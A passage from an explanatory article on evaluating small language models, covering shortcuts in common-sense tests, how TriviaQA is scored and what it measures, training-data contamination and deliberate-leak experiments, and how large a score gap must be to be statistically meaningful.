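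*BenchMarker*, a later audit by Balepur and colleagues, uses this distinction to define a shortcut. Suppose a model sees only the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might use relevant knowledge to infer that the question is probably about recycling. *BenchMarker* counts an item as having a shortcut only if strong models answer it correctly from the options alone but guess the question wrong. GPT-5 judged whether the guessed and real questions matched. It agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut".

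By this standard, an options-only score is an upper limit on how much a test rewards shortcuts. Small models are probably worse than Llama 2 70B or GPT-5 at guessing the question from the options, so if a small model does well without the question, a shortcut is the more likely explanation.

### What the other tests contain

**PIQA** tests physical common sense, such as knowing which tool or material suits a job. Crowd workers wrote its goals and solutions, many of them inspired by a website of do-it-yourself instructions. Its best-documented flaw is that models can often pick the right solution without being shown the goal. Language errors in the wrong solutions may make this easier. Chizhov and colleagues, using a model as a checker, found errors in 34% of the wrong solutions and 13% of the right ones. This comparison is more direct than the one for HellaSwag because each PIQA item has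 only one wrong solution.

Language errors can't be the main reason, though, because Gemma did even better without the question on the English part of Global PIQA. There the checker found errors in 15% of wrong solutions and 12% of right ones. *Global PIQA* asked its contributors, most of them language researchers, to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid absurd wrong answers. A likelier explanation is that a bad method is often bad for any purpose, so a model can reject it using the same physical knowledge that PIQA is meant to test. Adding the question still corrected about 60% of the mistakes Gemma made on PIQA without it, based on the scores that Chizhov and colleagues report. The English figures for Global PIQA are less certain, because they rest on only about 100 items.

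**SocialIQA** tests reasoning about why people do things, how they feel and what they will do next. Crowd workers wrote the questions from short descriptions of everyday events. Some of the wrong answers are right answers to a different question about the same event, so they sound natural and fit the situation. But social questions often have several reasonable answers. Someone who has just lost a match may feel sad, angry or tired. The SocialIQA paper reports human accuracy of only about 84%, so a model can lose points for answers that many people would accept.

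**CommonsenseQA** covers general everyday knowledge. Its questions are based on ConceptNet, a database that links concepts by relations such as "is found at". Crowd workers saw one concept with three others related to it in the same way, and wrote questions for which only one of the three should be correct. The options are closely related, so wrong ones are harder to eliminate, but more than one may fit. The options are short, so a model can easily favour another wording of the right answer, as in the question about the whirlpool bath.

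**OpenBookQA** is named after a small "book" of elementary science facts. Crowd workers wrote each question so that answering it requires one of these facts and some additional common knowledge. For example, a question based on the fact that metals conduct heat might ask which spoon will get hot in a pan of soup. The usual zero-shot prompt leaves out the book, so the test measures both whether the model has learned the fact and whether it can apply it. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these failed.

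**ARC** consists of science questions from school exams. Its Challenge set contains the questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one that searched for matching text and one that looked for words that often occur together. Challenge questions therefore don't necessarily require reasoning. *BenchMarker*, an audit by Balepur and colleagues, found writing flaws mostly in tests written by crowd workers or machines, and less in questions that teachers wrote for students, such as ARC's. These flaws tend to lower accuracy, and removing the affected items changed model rankings by more than chance would. ARC's main problem for language models is that exam questions often depend on the other answer options, which the model doesn't see under cloze scoring.

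**BoolQ** tests reading with yes/no questions from real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Because the people asking wanted to know the answers, the questions sound more natural than most that crowd workers write for tests. But about 62% of the answers are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores about 62%, close to the 63.6% of the best billion-parameter model in the results from Gu and colleagues. A small model's BoolQ score may therefore show mainly how often it answers "yes", and it can rise by several points because that rate changes, with no improvement in reading.

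## What does TriviaQA measure?

TriviaQA mainly measures how many well-documented facts a language model has stored in its parameters. One question asks which 20th-century artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. The test gives no options to choose from, so a model that hasn't learned the name Marcel Duchamp will almost certainly get this wrong, however well it reasons.

### From a reading test to a memory test

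TriviaQA began as a test of reading. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) wanted questions that people had written for their own enjoyment, so they collected about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They then looked for texts to go with the questions by searching Bing for each one, downloading the top results (except trivia sites) and adding the Wikipedia articles on whatever the question mentioned. They kept only documents that contained the answer, about six per question.

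The quiz writers had never seen the evidence documents, so their questions rarely use the same wording. In a sample of 100 questions with Wikipedia evidence, 40% required combining information from several sentences. The best model in the original paper answered about 40% of the questions correctly.

A human annotator scored 79.7% when given the Wikipedia documents. That figure is not a suitable human baseline for today's version of the test, because it doesn't measure how many quiz questions a person can answer from memory. The annotator could read the documents and was told to give no answer if they lacked the necessary facts, so much of the remaining 20% reflects gaps in the documents.

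*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) fine-tuned Google's T5 models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, to answer questions without the documents. It called this task "closed-book question answering". Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, then tested their model without fine-tuning. They report that it scored 68.0% with one solved example in the prompt, matching a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

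Small models are now tested on this closed-book version. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that EleutherAI's harness leaves out the documents because they don't always contain the facts needed to answer the questions.

### How a program marks a written answer

About 93% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, so Joshi and colleagues also accept the alternative names that Wikipedia lists for each title. For the painting question, the accepted answers include "Duchamp", "Henri-Robert-Marcel Duchamp", the pseudonym "R.Mutt" and the adjective "Duchampian".

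The usual measure is exact match, which gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to an accepted one after some cleaning up. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes one version:

1. The model sees 32 solved examples and the new question, and continues the text.
2. The program keeps everything up to the first line break, comma or full stop.
3. It converts the answer to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and articles such as "the".
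4. It compares the result with the accepted answers.

The second step stops a base model from losing credit when it keeps writing after giving the right answer. But applied literally, it would also shorten "John F. Kennedy" to "John F", which is unlikely to be on any list of accepted answers. Other programs cut only at the line break.

Exact match rejects some answers that any person would accept. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a video game whose release date is "8 September 2010" in the answer key. A model answered "September 8, 2010", and the program marked it wrong. Joshi and colleagues checked 100 answers that the program had rejected and found similar cases. Three were valid answers missing from the key, the key was faulty for another three, and 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

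*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) had people judge several models' answers and concluded that exact match severely underestimates the models, mostly because a correct answer can be written in different ways. Its main results are for Natural Questions, which has an average of 1.2 accepted answers per question. TriviaQA has an average of 13.7, so exact match is probably fairer there.

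The term "exact match" also covers different scoring rules. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of models with 0.6 to 2.2 billion parameters, counts an answer as correct if an accepted name appears anywhere in the model's output. That rule would accept "The painter was Marcel Duchamp", which the stricter rule rejects. It would also accept a list of five painters that includes Duchamp.

Solved examples make a large difference because they show a base model what kind of reply to give. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy in percent at six of its eight sizes.

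| Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 7.6 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 31.3 | 35.9 | 42.3 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

The examples hardly ever contain the answer to the new question, so most of the gain must come from showing the model what form the answer should take. The model with 1.3 billion parameters scored slightly higher with 64 examples than the model twice its size with none. A zero-shot score on TriviaQA therefore understates a small base model's factual knowledge, and a comparison between two models means little unless both were given the same number of examples.

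### No floor from guessing

A model that knows nothing scores close to zero on TriviaQA, so the result needs no correction for chance. (Educated guesses do succeed occasionally. Most questions name the kind of thing they want, such as a politician or an essential oil, and some answers come up often.)

TriviaQA scores are also more precise for weak models because the model can't guess from a list of options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 4% of 10,000 questions. On a four-option test, it would score about 28% by guessing on the rest, and the luck of those guesses would give any estimate of what it knows a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If it had to write its answers, the standard error would be about 0.2 points.

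Very small models all score near zero on TriviaQA, where a real difference between two training recipes may amount to a fraction of a point. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the facts or may not reply in the expected form. Scoring in bits per byte avoids both problems, since the model doesn't have to write anything. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also raises TriviaQA's signal-to-noise ratio from 28 to 62 for models with a billion parameters.

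### Which facts does a model store?

A model is more likely to know a fact if its training data mentions that fact often. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the relevant training documents for each TriviaQA question. For a question asking where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

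The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. Errors like these normally weaken a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger than the measured one.

To check whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how accurately people answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in language models.

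They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that frequent mentions cause a model to learn a fact.

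Accuracy also depends on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant training documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. Small models therefore miss many facts that appear many times in their training text, as well as obscure ones.

Accuracy on rare facts improves very slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of model size. If that line held, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, about six million times as many as its largest version has. That extrapolation is too long to trust as a forecast, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a recent survey, finds that failures on rarely mentioned facts persist even though larger models have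 improved average performance.

### Repeated questions

Many of TriviaQA's test questions have near-copies in its training set. For example, the test question "What is measured by a Hygrometer?" appears in the training set as "what does a hygrometer measure?" In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 test questions by hand and found near-copies for 33.6% of them. Across the whole test set, 71.7% of questions have the same answer as some training question.

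They then split the test accordingly and compared several systems that all had access to the training questions. The table lists the percentage accuracy of three of them.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, answering from memory | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
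| Fusion-in-Decoder, reading 100 Wikipedia documents | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |

BART, a fine-tuned language model, did slightly worse than a program that only looks up the most similar training question and copies its answer. Almost all of BART's score came from questions or answers that appeared in its fine-tuning data. It answered only 0.8% of the other questions correctly. That figure probably exaggerates its reliance on the overlap a little, because answers that never appear in the training set tend to be rarer and so harder to learn from any text.

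This problem mostly disappears when researchers test a base model without fine-tuning. Even 64 solved examples are less than 0.1% of the training questions, so they will seldom include a duplicate. The problem returns if a developer adds TriviaQA's training set to a model's training data, which would give the model the answers to about a third of the test without a single test question leaking. (The quiz websites are another possible source of leaks, since web text may include their pages.)

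### The phi models

Microsoft's phi models show how far TriviaQA scores can diverge from scores on the other benchmarks. Microsoft trained them on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text (text written by other language models). The table compares their scores, in percent, with those of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral. The scores are from the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024).

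| Test | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Phi-3-small (7B) | Phi-3-medium (14B) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 61.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.9 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 78.6 |
| Winogrande | 70.8 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 54.2 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 82.5 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 46.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.0 | 58.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

Mistral 7B comes last on the first four tests and first on TriviaQA, where it beats a phi model twice its size. Some of phi's lead on the other tests may come from the test format. Mistral's 54.2% on Winogrande is barely above chance, while the older Llama 2 7B got 69% when other researchers tested it by scoring the words after the gap. But the format can't easily explain phi's 36-point lead on GSM8K, where models write out their working.

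Open-1B trailed OLMo 2 1B by similar margins on HellaSwag (19 points) and TriviaQA (20 points), which suggests that it had learned less in general, not just fewer facts.

Limited capacity can't fully explain the low TriviaQA score, though the phi-3 report attributes it to a small model having too little room for facts. Phi-3-small has as many parameters as Mistral 7B but scores 17 points lower. It also scores six points lower than phi-3-mini, which is about half its size.

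The training data explains more. According to the same report, the developers deliberately removed some facts, such as the result of a particular day's Premier League match, to leave more capacity for reasoning. The later *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares phi-3-medium with a model of similar size, 13 billion parameters, trained only on synthetic text. The synthetic-data model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test, and 0.8 higher on MMLU, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points.

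The trade-off may still come from limited capacity, if facts and reasoning skills compete for the same parameters. The experiment doesn't settle this, because synthetic text could improve reasoning by explaining each step clearly, even if leaving out facts frees no capacity.

Synthetic text can also contain plenty of facts. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on text that another model generated from a chosen set of articles. Each model in the study wrote on 500 Wikipedia topics, and its individual claims were checked against Wikipedia. The synthetic-text models were the most accurate in every size group, although the others had trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens. However, the choice of articles determines what such a model can know, and learning about elephants doesn't teach it about giraffes. Quiz writers don't choose topics to match a training set,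 so such a model could do well on its own topics and still score poorly on TriviaQA.

### A weakness or a design choice?

The phi models score low on TriviaQA largely because their developers chose training data that they knew would lower the score. While planning phi-4, Abdin and colleagues tried several mixtures of training data on smaller runs. A model trained on a mixture with more ordinary web text scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than one trained on the mixture they finally used. The two models had the same average across eight tests, but the first was worse at programming, and they decided against its mixture. The developers kept some web pages rich in facts, partly because models trained only on synthetic text scored badly on knowledge tests and made up more false statements.

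A low TriviaQA score can also be treated as a weakness because a model that lacks a fact may give a false answer instead of "I don't know". Exact match gives both responses zero, so TriviaQA can't show how often this happens.

Missing facts matter less if the model can look things up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* argues for small models that store as few facts as possible and retrieve them from outside sources. For such a model, a low closed-book score is close to the intended result, and a better test would supply the documents, as TriviaQA originally did. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) introduces a newer quiz test and warns against reading the test's scores as a general measure of intelligence.

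But a small model's main attraction is often that it runs without an internet connection. Microsoft demonstrated phi-3-mini running offline on an iPhone, where it can't search the web for a fact its developers filtered out of its training data.

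## Have the models already seen the questions?

They have probably seen some of them. Every test in the standard battery has been on the public web for years, and so have many of the texts from which its creators made the items. A model's training data can raise its score in four ways:

- It contains the test items themselves, with the answers.
- It contains the text behind the items, such as the WikiHow pages that supplied many of HellaSwag's true endings or the quiz websites behind TriviaQA.
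- It contains practice at the same kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions from other exams.
- The developers selected it because models trained on it score well on these tests.

Strictly, only copies of the test items count as contamination, because they can raise a score without adding any ability. A model that has read WikiHow or practised answering multiple-choice questions by letter has learned something it can use elsewhere, though its score may still exaggerate its advantage over a model that hasn't.

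### Searching the training data for copies

The usual way to look for contamination goes back to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for word sequences that also appear in the tests, and sorted the test questions into "clean" and "dirty" ones. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which follows the same procedure, uses sequences of 13 words. The difference in accuracy between the two groups gives a rough estimate of how much the copies helped. The Llama 3 report estimated possible gains of up to 14 points on HellaSwag and 8 on PIQA, according to Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

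Such a comparison assumes that the dirty questions would otherwise be as hard as the clean ones. In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched OLMo 2's training data for MMLU questions and found 24% of them word for word, compared with 1% in the data for the first OLMo. OLMo 2 7B was 6.2 points more accurate on those questions than on the rest. This may not be the effect of a leak, because Llama 3.1 8B was 8.4 points more accurate on them, and all the other models in the comparison also did better. Those models may have seen the same web pages, or the questions may be easier. Some matches weren't leaks, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere.

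Developers now use the same kind of search to remove documents before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan of all the training data against 208 tests, using a program from the Allen Institute for AI. The program samples short word sequences from each document. When a sequence occurs in a test item, the program checks how far the match extends on either side and gives the document a score. The developers removed the more than 88,000 documents that scored 0.85 or higher. They did this only for the 18 tests on which they report results, so items from the other 190 may remain.

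Searches of training data for questions from the standard benchmarks usually find very little. *FLUX* (2026) reports 243 contaminated documents among about 62 million. Almost half contained MMLU material, while OpenBookQA and SocialIQA accounted for one document each. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a model with 135 million parameters, says that 23 training examples were removed because they overlapped with ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag or PIQA. It rightly calls this "not a proof of zero contamination".

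*K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search won't find paraphrased or translated items. Short items are also hard to match. A PIQA goal such as "how do you stab something?" has fewer than 13 words, so the program has to match the solutions as well. A match may also not be a sign of leaked test questions. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language models, the developers had to exclude Quranic verses and other widely quoted texts that appear in both the tests and ordinary documents. One such text matched 11,485 documents.

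*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search that can also catch reworded questions. A small model converts test questions and passages of training text into embeddings. If a question and a passage have similar enough embeddings, or share enough word sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the passage really reveals the question. The developers used this search on the data used after pretraining, which is much smaller than a web crawl.

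### What base models recite

A base model often keeps writing after it has answered a question, and the extra text can also reveal a leak. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four large base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them write until they reached the output limit. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the options and the right answer, and the item wasn't in the prompt.

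Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 6.9% of MMLU and 2.7% of ARC-Challenge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced nothing from OpenBookQA or ARC-Challenge and almost nothing from MMLU. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of Winogrande, but this is weak evidence of a leak because a model shown one sentence of a Winogrande pair can write the other by changing a word.

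No model reproduced a complete item from HellaSwag or PIQA, but the training data may still have included questions from those tests. A HellaSwag item counted as leaked only if a model reproduced all four endings, three of which are odd machine-written text. A model could have memorized the true ending well enough to choose it without being able to reproduce the other three.

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each score with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so the figures imply that ERNIE recited 427 and answered 71 of the other 73 correctly, or 97%. It may have memorised those as well, or it may find the test easy. The recitations are very strong evidence that the test was in the training data, but the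 recalculated score is a penalty for reciting, not an estimate of what ERNIE would have scored if it hadn't seen the test.

### Adding test items on purpose

Several groups have deliberately trained models on test items to measure how much leaked items raise a score. In the most extreme of these experiments, described in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on the public test questions of HELM-lite, a set of ten tests that includes MMLU and OpenBookQA. One of the models, a version of BART with 69 million parameters, was trained on the questions about 50 times.

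After training on nine of the ten tests, this model scored 88.5% on MMLU. The best model on the public leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. On OpenBookQA, the test left out of its training, the small model scored 0%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model apparently didn't answer in the right format. The experiment shows that a tiny model can top a leaderboard from memory alone. It is weak evidence about accidental leaks, where a few copies of a test are mixed into billions of tokens of other text.

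Bordt and colleagues deliberately leaked test questions into the training data of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, inserting them at random positions in web text. The questions came from HellaSwag, Winogrande, PIQA, ARC-Easy, SocialIQA, BoolQ and MMLU. Some appeared four times, some as many as 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. The researchers first removed near-duplicates from the tests, because a leaked question could otherwise have given away the answer to one they had held back.

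The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent on the mixture of tests. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommends.

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

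The smallest model did better on questions that appeared 12 times in its training text than a model 13 times its size did on new questions. Bordt and colleagues estimate that even one copy could raise the 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by up to 3 points, although one copy of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of its training text.

The effect fades when training continues on new text. In one experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in the smallest model's training, then trained it on another five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. By the end, the model was no more accurate on the leaked questions, even ones it had seen 144 times, than on the others. When the later training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model never completely forgot the questions.

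They found similar forgetting in a larger model. They took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B and trained it on four copies each of HellaSwag, Winogrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Winogrande and ARC-Easy scores were back to normal, while HellaSwag and PIQA were still about 2 points too high.

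This is fairly reassuring for fully trained small models. OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies of a question early in training probably make little difference. However, Bordt and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed as they added text, while a larger web crawl may contain more copies. The model also has little time to forget questions that leak in near the end of training.

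Leaked test questions affect short training runs more, and developers use these runs to compare datasets. The 2-billion-parameter models that Qian and colleagues used to compare evaluation set-ups were trained on only 2.5 times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. At twice the recommended amount, 12 copies of the leaked questions still gave the smallest model in the Bordt study an 18-point advantage on them. A dataset could therefore win such a comparison because it contains more test questions.

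To test the effect of a late leak, Godey and colleagues mixed test questions from many benchmarks into the training text during the last phase of training. The table compares these models with versions that had no deliberate leak, with each model given five solved examples.

| Gaperon model | HellaSwag, no deliberate leak | HellaSwag, leaked | MMLU, no deliberate leak | MMLU, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
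| 1.5 billion | 51.8% | 53.5% | – | – |
| 8 billion | 72.7% | 74.5% | 52.0% | 64.9% |
| 24 billion | 75.6% | 88.3% | 52.2% | 79.8% |

The smallest model hardly benefited, and even the largest didn't reach the near-perfect scores that Bordt and colleagues recorded with 144 copies. One likely reason is that Bordt and colleagues inserted exactly the text they later tested, while Godey and colleagues varied it, for instance by shuffling the answer options. Godey and colleagues also suggest that the other text in the mixture prevented complete memorisation. When test questions made up more than 75% of the mixture, the models memorised them but scored very badly if the evaluation prompt differed even slightly from the training format.

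Contamination changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the results of 47 public models on original and reworded questions. It checked the method on 74 versions of Llama 2 7B whose exposure to the test was known. Among the public models, contamination raised scores but rarely changed their order. ERNIE is an exception, and a model whose developer carefully cleans the training data may still rank below one whose developer doesn't.

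### When the source text is in the training data

HellaSwag is especially vulnerable to leaks of its source text, because each true ending is what came next in a WikiHow article or video caption. A model trained on the article has seen the right answer, even if its training data contained no copy of HellaSwag. Godey and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for the last sentence of each WikiHow opening followed by the true ending, and found 19% of these passages, typically about a dozen times each.

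OLMo 2 1B scored 76.7% on those items and 72.4% on all the WikiHow items. The other seven models in the comparison also did better on the matched items, but only by 0.5 to 2.6 points. OLMo's larger gain may come from memorization, but it would add less than one point to the score on the whole test because the matched items make up about 13% of HellaSwag.

Exact copies therefore can't explain why OLMo 2 1B beats the 1.5-billion-parameter Gaperon model by 16 points. General familiarity with how-to articles may explain some of the gap, since OLMo leads by 19 points on the WikiHow items and by 11 on the video captions. But the WikiHow items may also separate good models from weak ones more clearly, and Godey and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question.

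LAMBADA has the same weakness because its passages come from books. Godey and colleagues left a large book collection out of their training data for copyright reasons, and they suspect that models trained on it have an advantage on this test.

There is also evidence that memorisation isn't the main reason models do well on HellaSwag without its openings. Chizhov and colleagues took the items on which a model chose the same ending with and without the opening, and checked whether these had closer near-duplicates in the training set than other items did. They found no significant difference for Llama 3.2 1B, and the other models showed the same pattern. Llama's own training data isn't public, so "the training set" presumably means the training questions published with HellaSwag. If so, the result makes it less likely that the models learned the answers from those questions, but they may still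 have seen copies of the test items or the WikiHow articles. Chizhov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude contamination in models with undisclosed training data.

### Practice at the same kind of task

Training on test questions can also improve results on a different test. Godey and colleagues evaluated their contaminated 8-billion-parameter model on CareQA, a medical test they had kept out of its training. The model scored 56.3% when test questions made up 16% of the last training mixture, compared with 39.4% without the deliberate leak. On StoryCloze, where a model picks the ending of a short story, the gain was less than a point. The model may have learned some medical knowledge from MMLU, but it had probably also become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

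Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean applying knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They don't consider this malpractice, since it doesn't require any test data. But it makes a comparison between two models misleading if only one was trained on the task.

To compare models fairly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune them all on the same task-relevant data before testing them. Without this step, newer models score higher on MMLU than older ones that used the same amount of computing in pretraining. After it, they found that old and new models follow the same trend, so the newer models' apparent advantage came largely from having already trained on such data.

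MMLU accuracy normally stays near chance until models reach a certain size, which makes the ability seem to emerge suddenly. After the adjustment, which gives all models equal practice, accuracy starts to rise at much smaller sizes. This fits the earlier evidence that a small model can have learned an answer but be unable to give the right letter.

Giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test makes comparisons fairer, but the score then measures what a model can do after some fine-tuning, not what the base model does zero-shot. The adjustment probably matters less for HellaSwag with cloze scoring, because every base model has already been trained extensively to continue text.

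Training on similar questions does not always help either. Before the experiments with leaked test questions, Godey and colleagues trained their models on more instruction data, including the training sets of some benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score across English and French tests rose by only 0.1 points.

### Choosing training data for the scores

Developers usually filter web pages with a classifier that rates their quality, and they often choose the classifier by comparing the benchmark scores of models trained on the pages it selects. They may also optimise the mixture of training data directly for benchmark scores, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. The benchmarks then influence the training data even if it contains no test questions.

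These filters can also make an existing leak worse. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. The classifier used for OLMo 2 put every hidden MMLU question and GSM8K math problem in the top 5%. Its developers trained it to favour text resembling instruction data and popular posts from a forum for simple explanations, so a short question with a clear answer scores well. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, a leaked question that ranks this high becomes about 20 times as common in the data.

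It is harder to tell whether this selection improves the model or only its scores. Clear explanations of science should help a model with more than ARC. But Wettig and colleagues (2025) found that a popular filter for educational pages succeeds largely because it favours topics that match the benchmarks. Citing this finding, Godey and colleagues built a filter that selects for accurate, clear and coherent writing instead of educational value.

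The resulting models scored lower than many competitors on benchmarks, but a language model used as a judge often rated their writing higher. For continuations of recent scientific papers, for example, it ranked the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model above OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, although Gaperon did worse on science questions. Godey and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores alone can miss useful abilities.

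Their comparison has a problem similar to the one they criticise. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, and the quality filter had learned from labels produced by Llama 3.1 70B, so the developers had selected training data that a model closely related to the judge would rate highly. They also acknowledge that some of their technical choices may have lowered the benchmark scores. The results show that better scores and better-rated writing don't always go together, but they don't show which filter produces the more capable model.

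In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, models trained on filtered data scored 2.05 to 4.13 points higher than models trained on randomly selected data in four comparisons. Removing the test items that overlapped with the training data changed these gains by at most 0.05 points, so copied questions are an unlikely explanation. The filter could still favour text that happens to resemble the tests. Gains on very different tasks that played no part in choosing the filter would be better evidence that the model itself had improved.

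## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

Filtering the training data raised scores by 2 to 4 points in those comparisons, but scores also differ by chance. A test contains only a sample of the questions its creators could have written, and a model is only one of many that the same training recipe could have produced. A gain is evidence about the recipe only if it is larger than both kinds of chance variation.

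### Sampling error

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share *p* of all possible questions of some kind. Each question in the test then counts as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is the average over *n* questions, so its standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model that gets 60% of HellaSwag's 10,042 items right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/10,042) = 0.0049, or about 0.5 points. The score will be within 1.96 standard errors, or about one point, of the true value 95% of the time.

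A comparison between two models contains two such errors. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, so a gap has to exceed about 2.8 single-score standard errors to pass the usual 95% test. Two equally good models would show a gap that large in one comparison out of 20. The table applies this threshold to scores typical of billion-parameter models.

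| Test | Questions | Typical score | Standard error (points) | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 33% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 60% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 60% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 50% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 70% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 58% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 58% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
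| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 36% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 44% | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many questions. For a one-point gap to be statistically significant at scores around 60%, a test would need about 18,000 questions, more than any test in the battery has.

Some published scores are based on only part of a test. To save compute, Gu and colleagues use 1,000 random questions from each of HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Easy, SocialIQA and PIQA. This triples HellaSwag's standard error to about 1.5 points. Even a lead as large as OLMo-1B's over TinyLlama-1.1B on HellaSwag, 65.2% to 60.8%, would only just be statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

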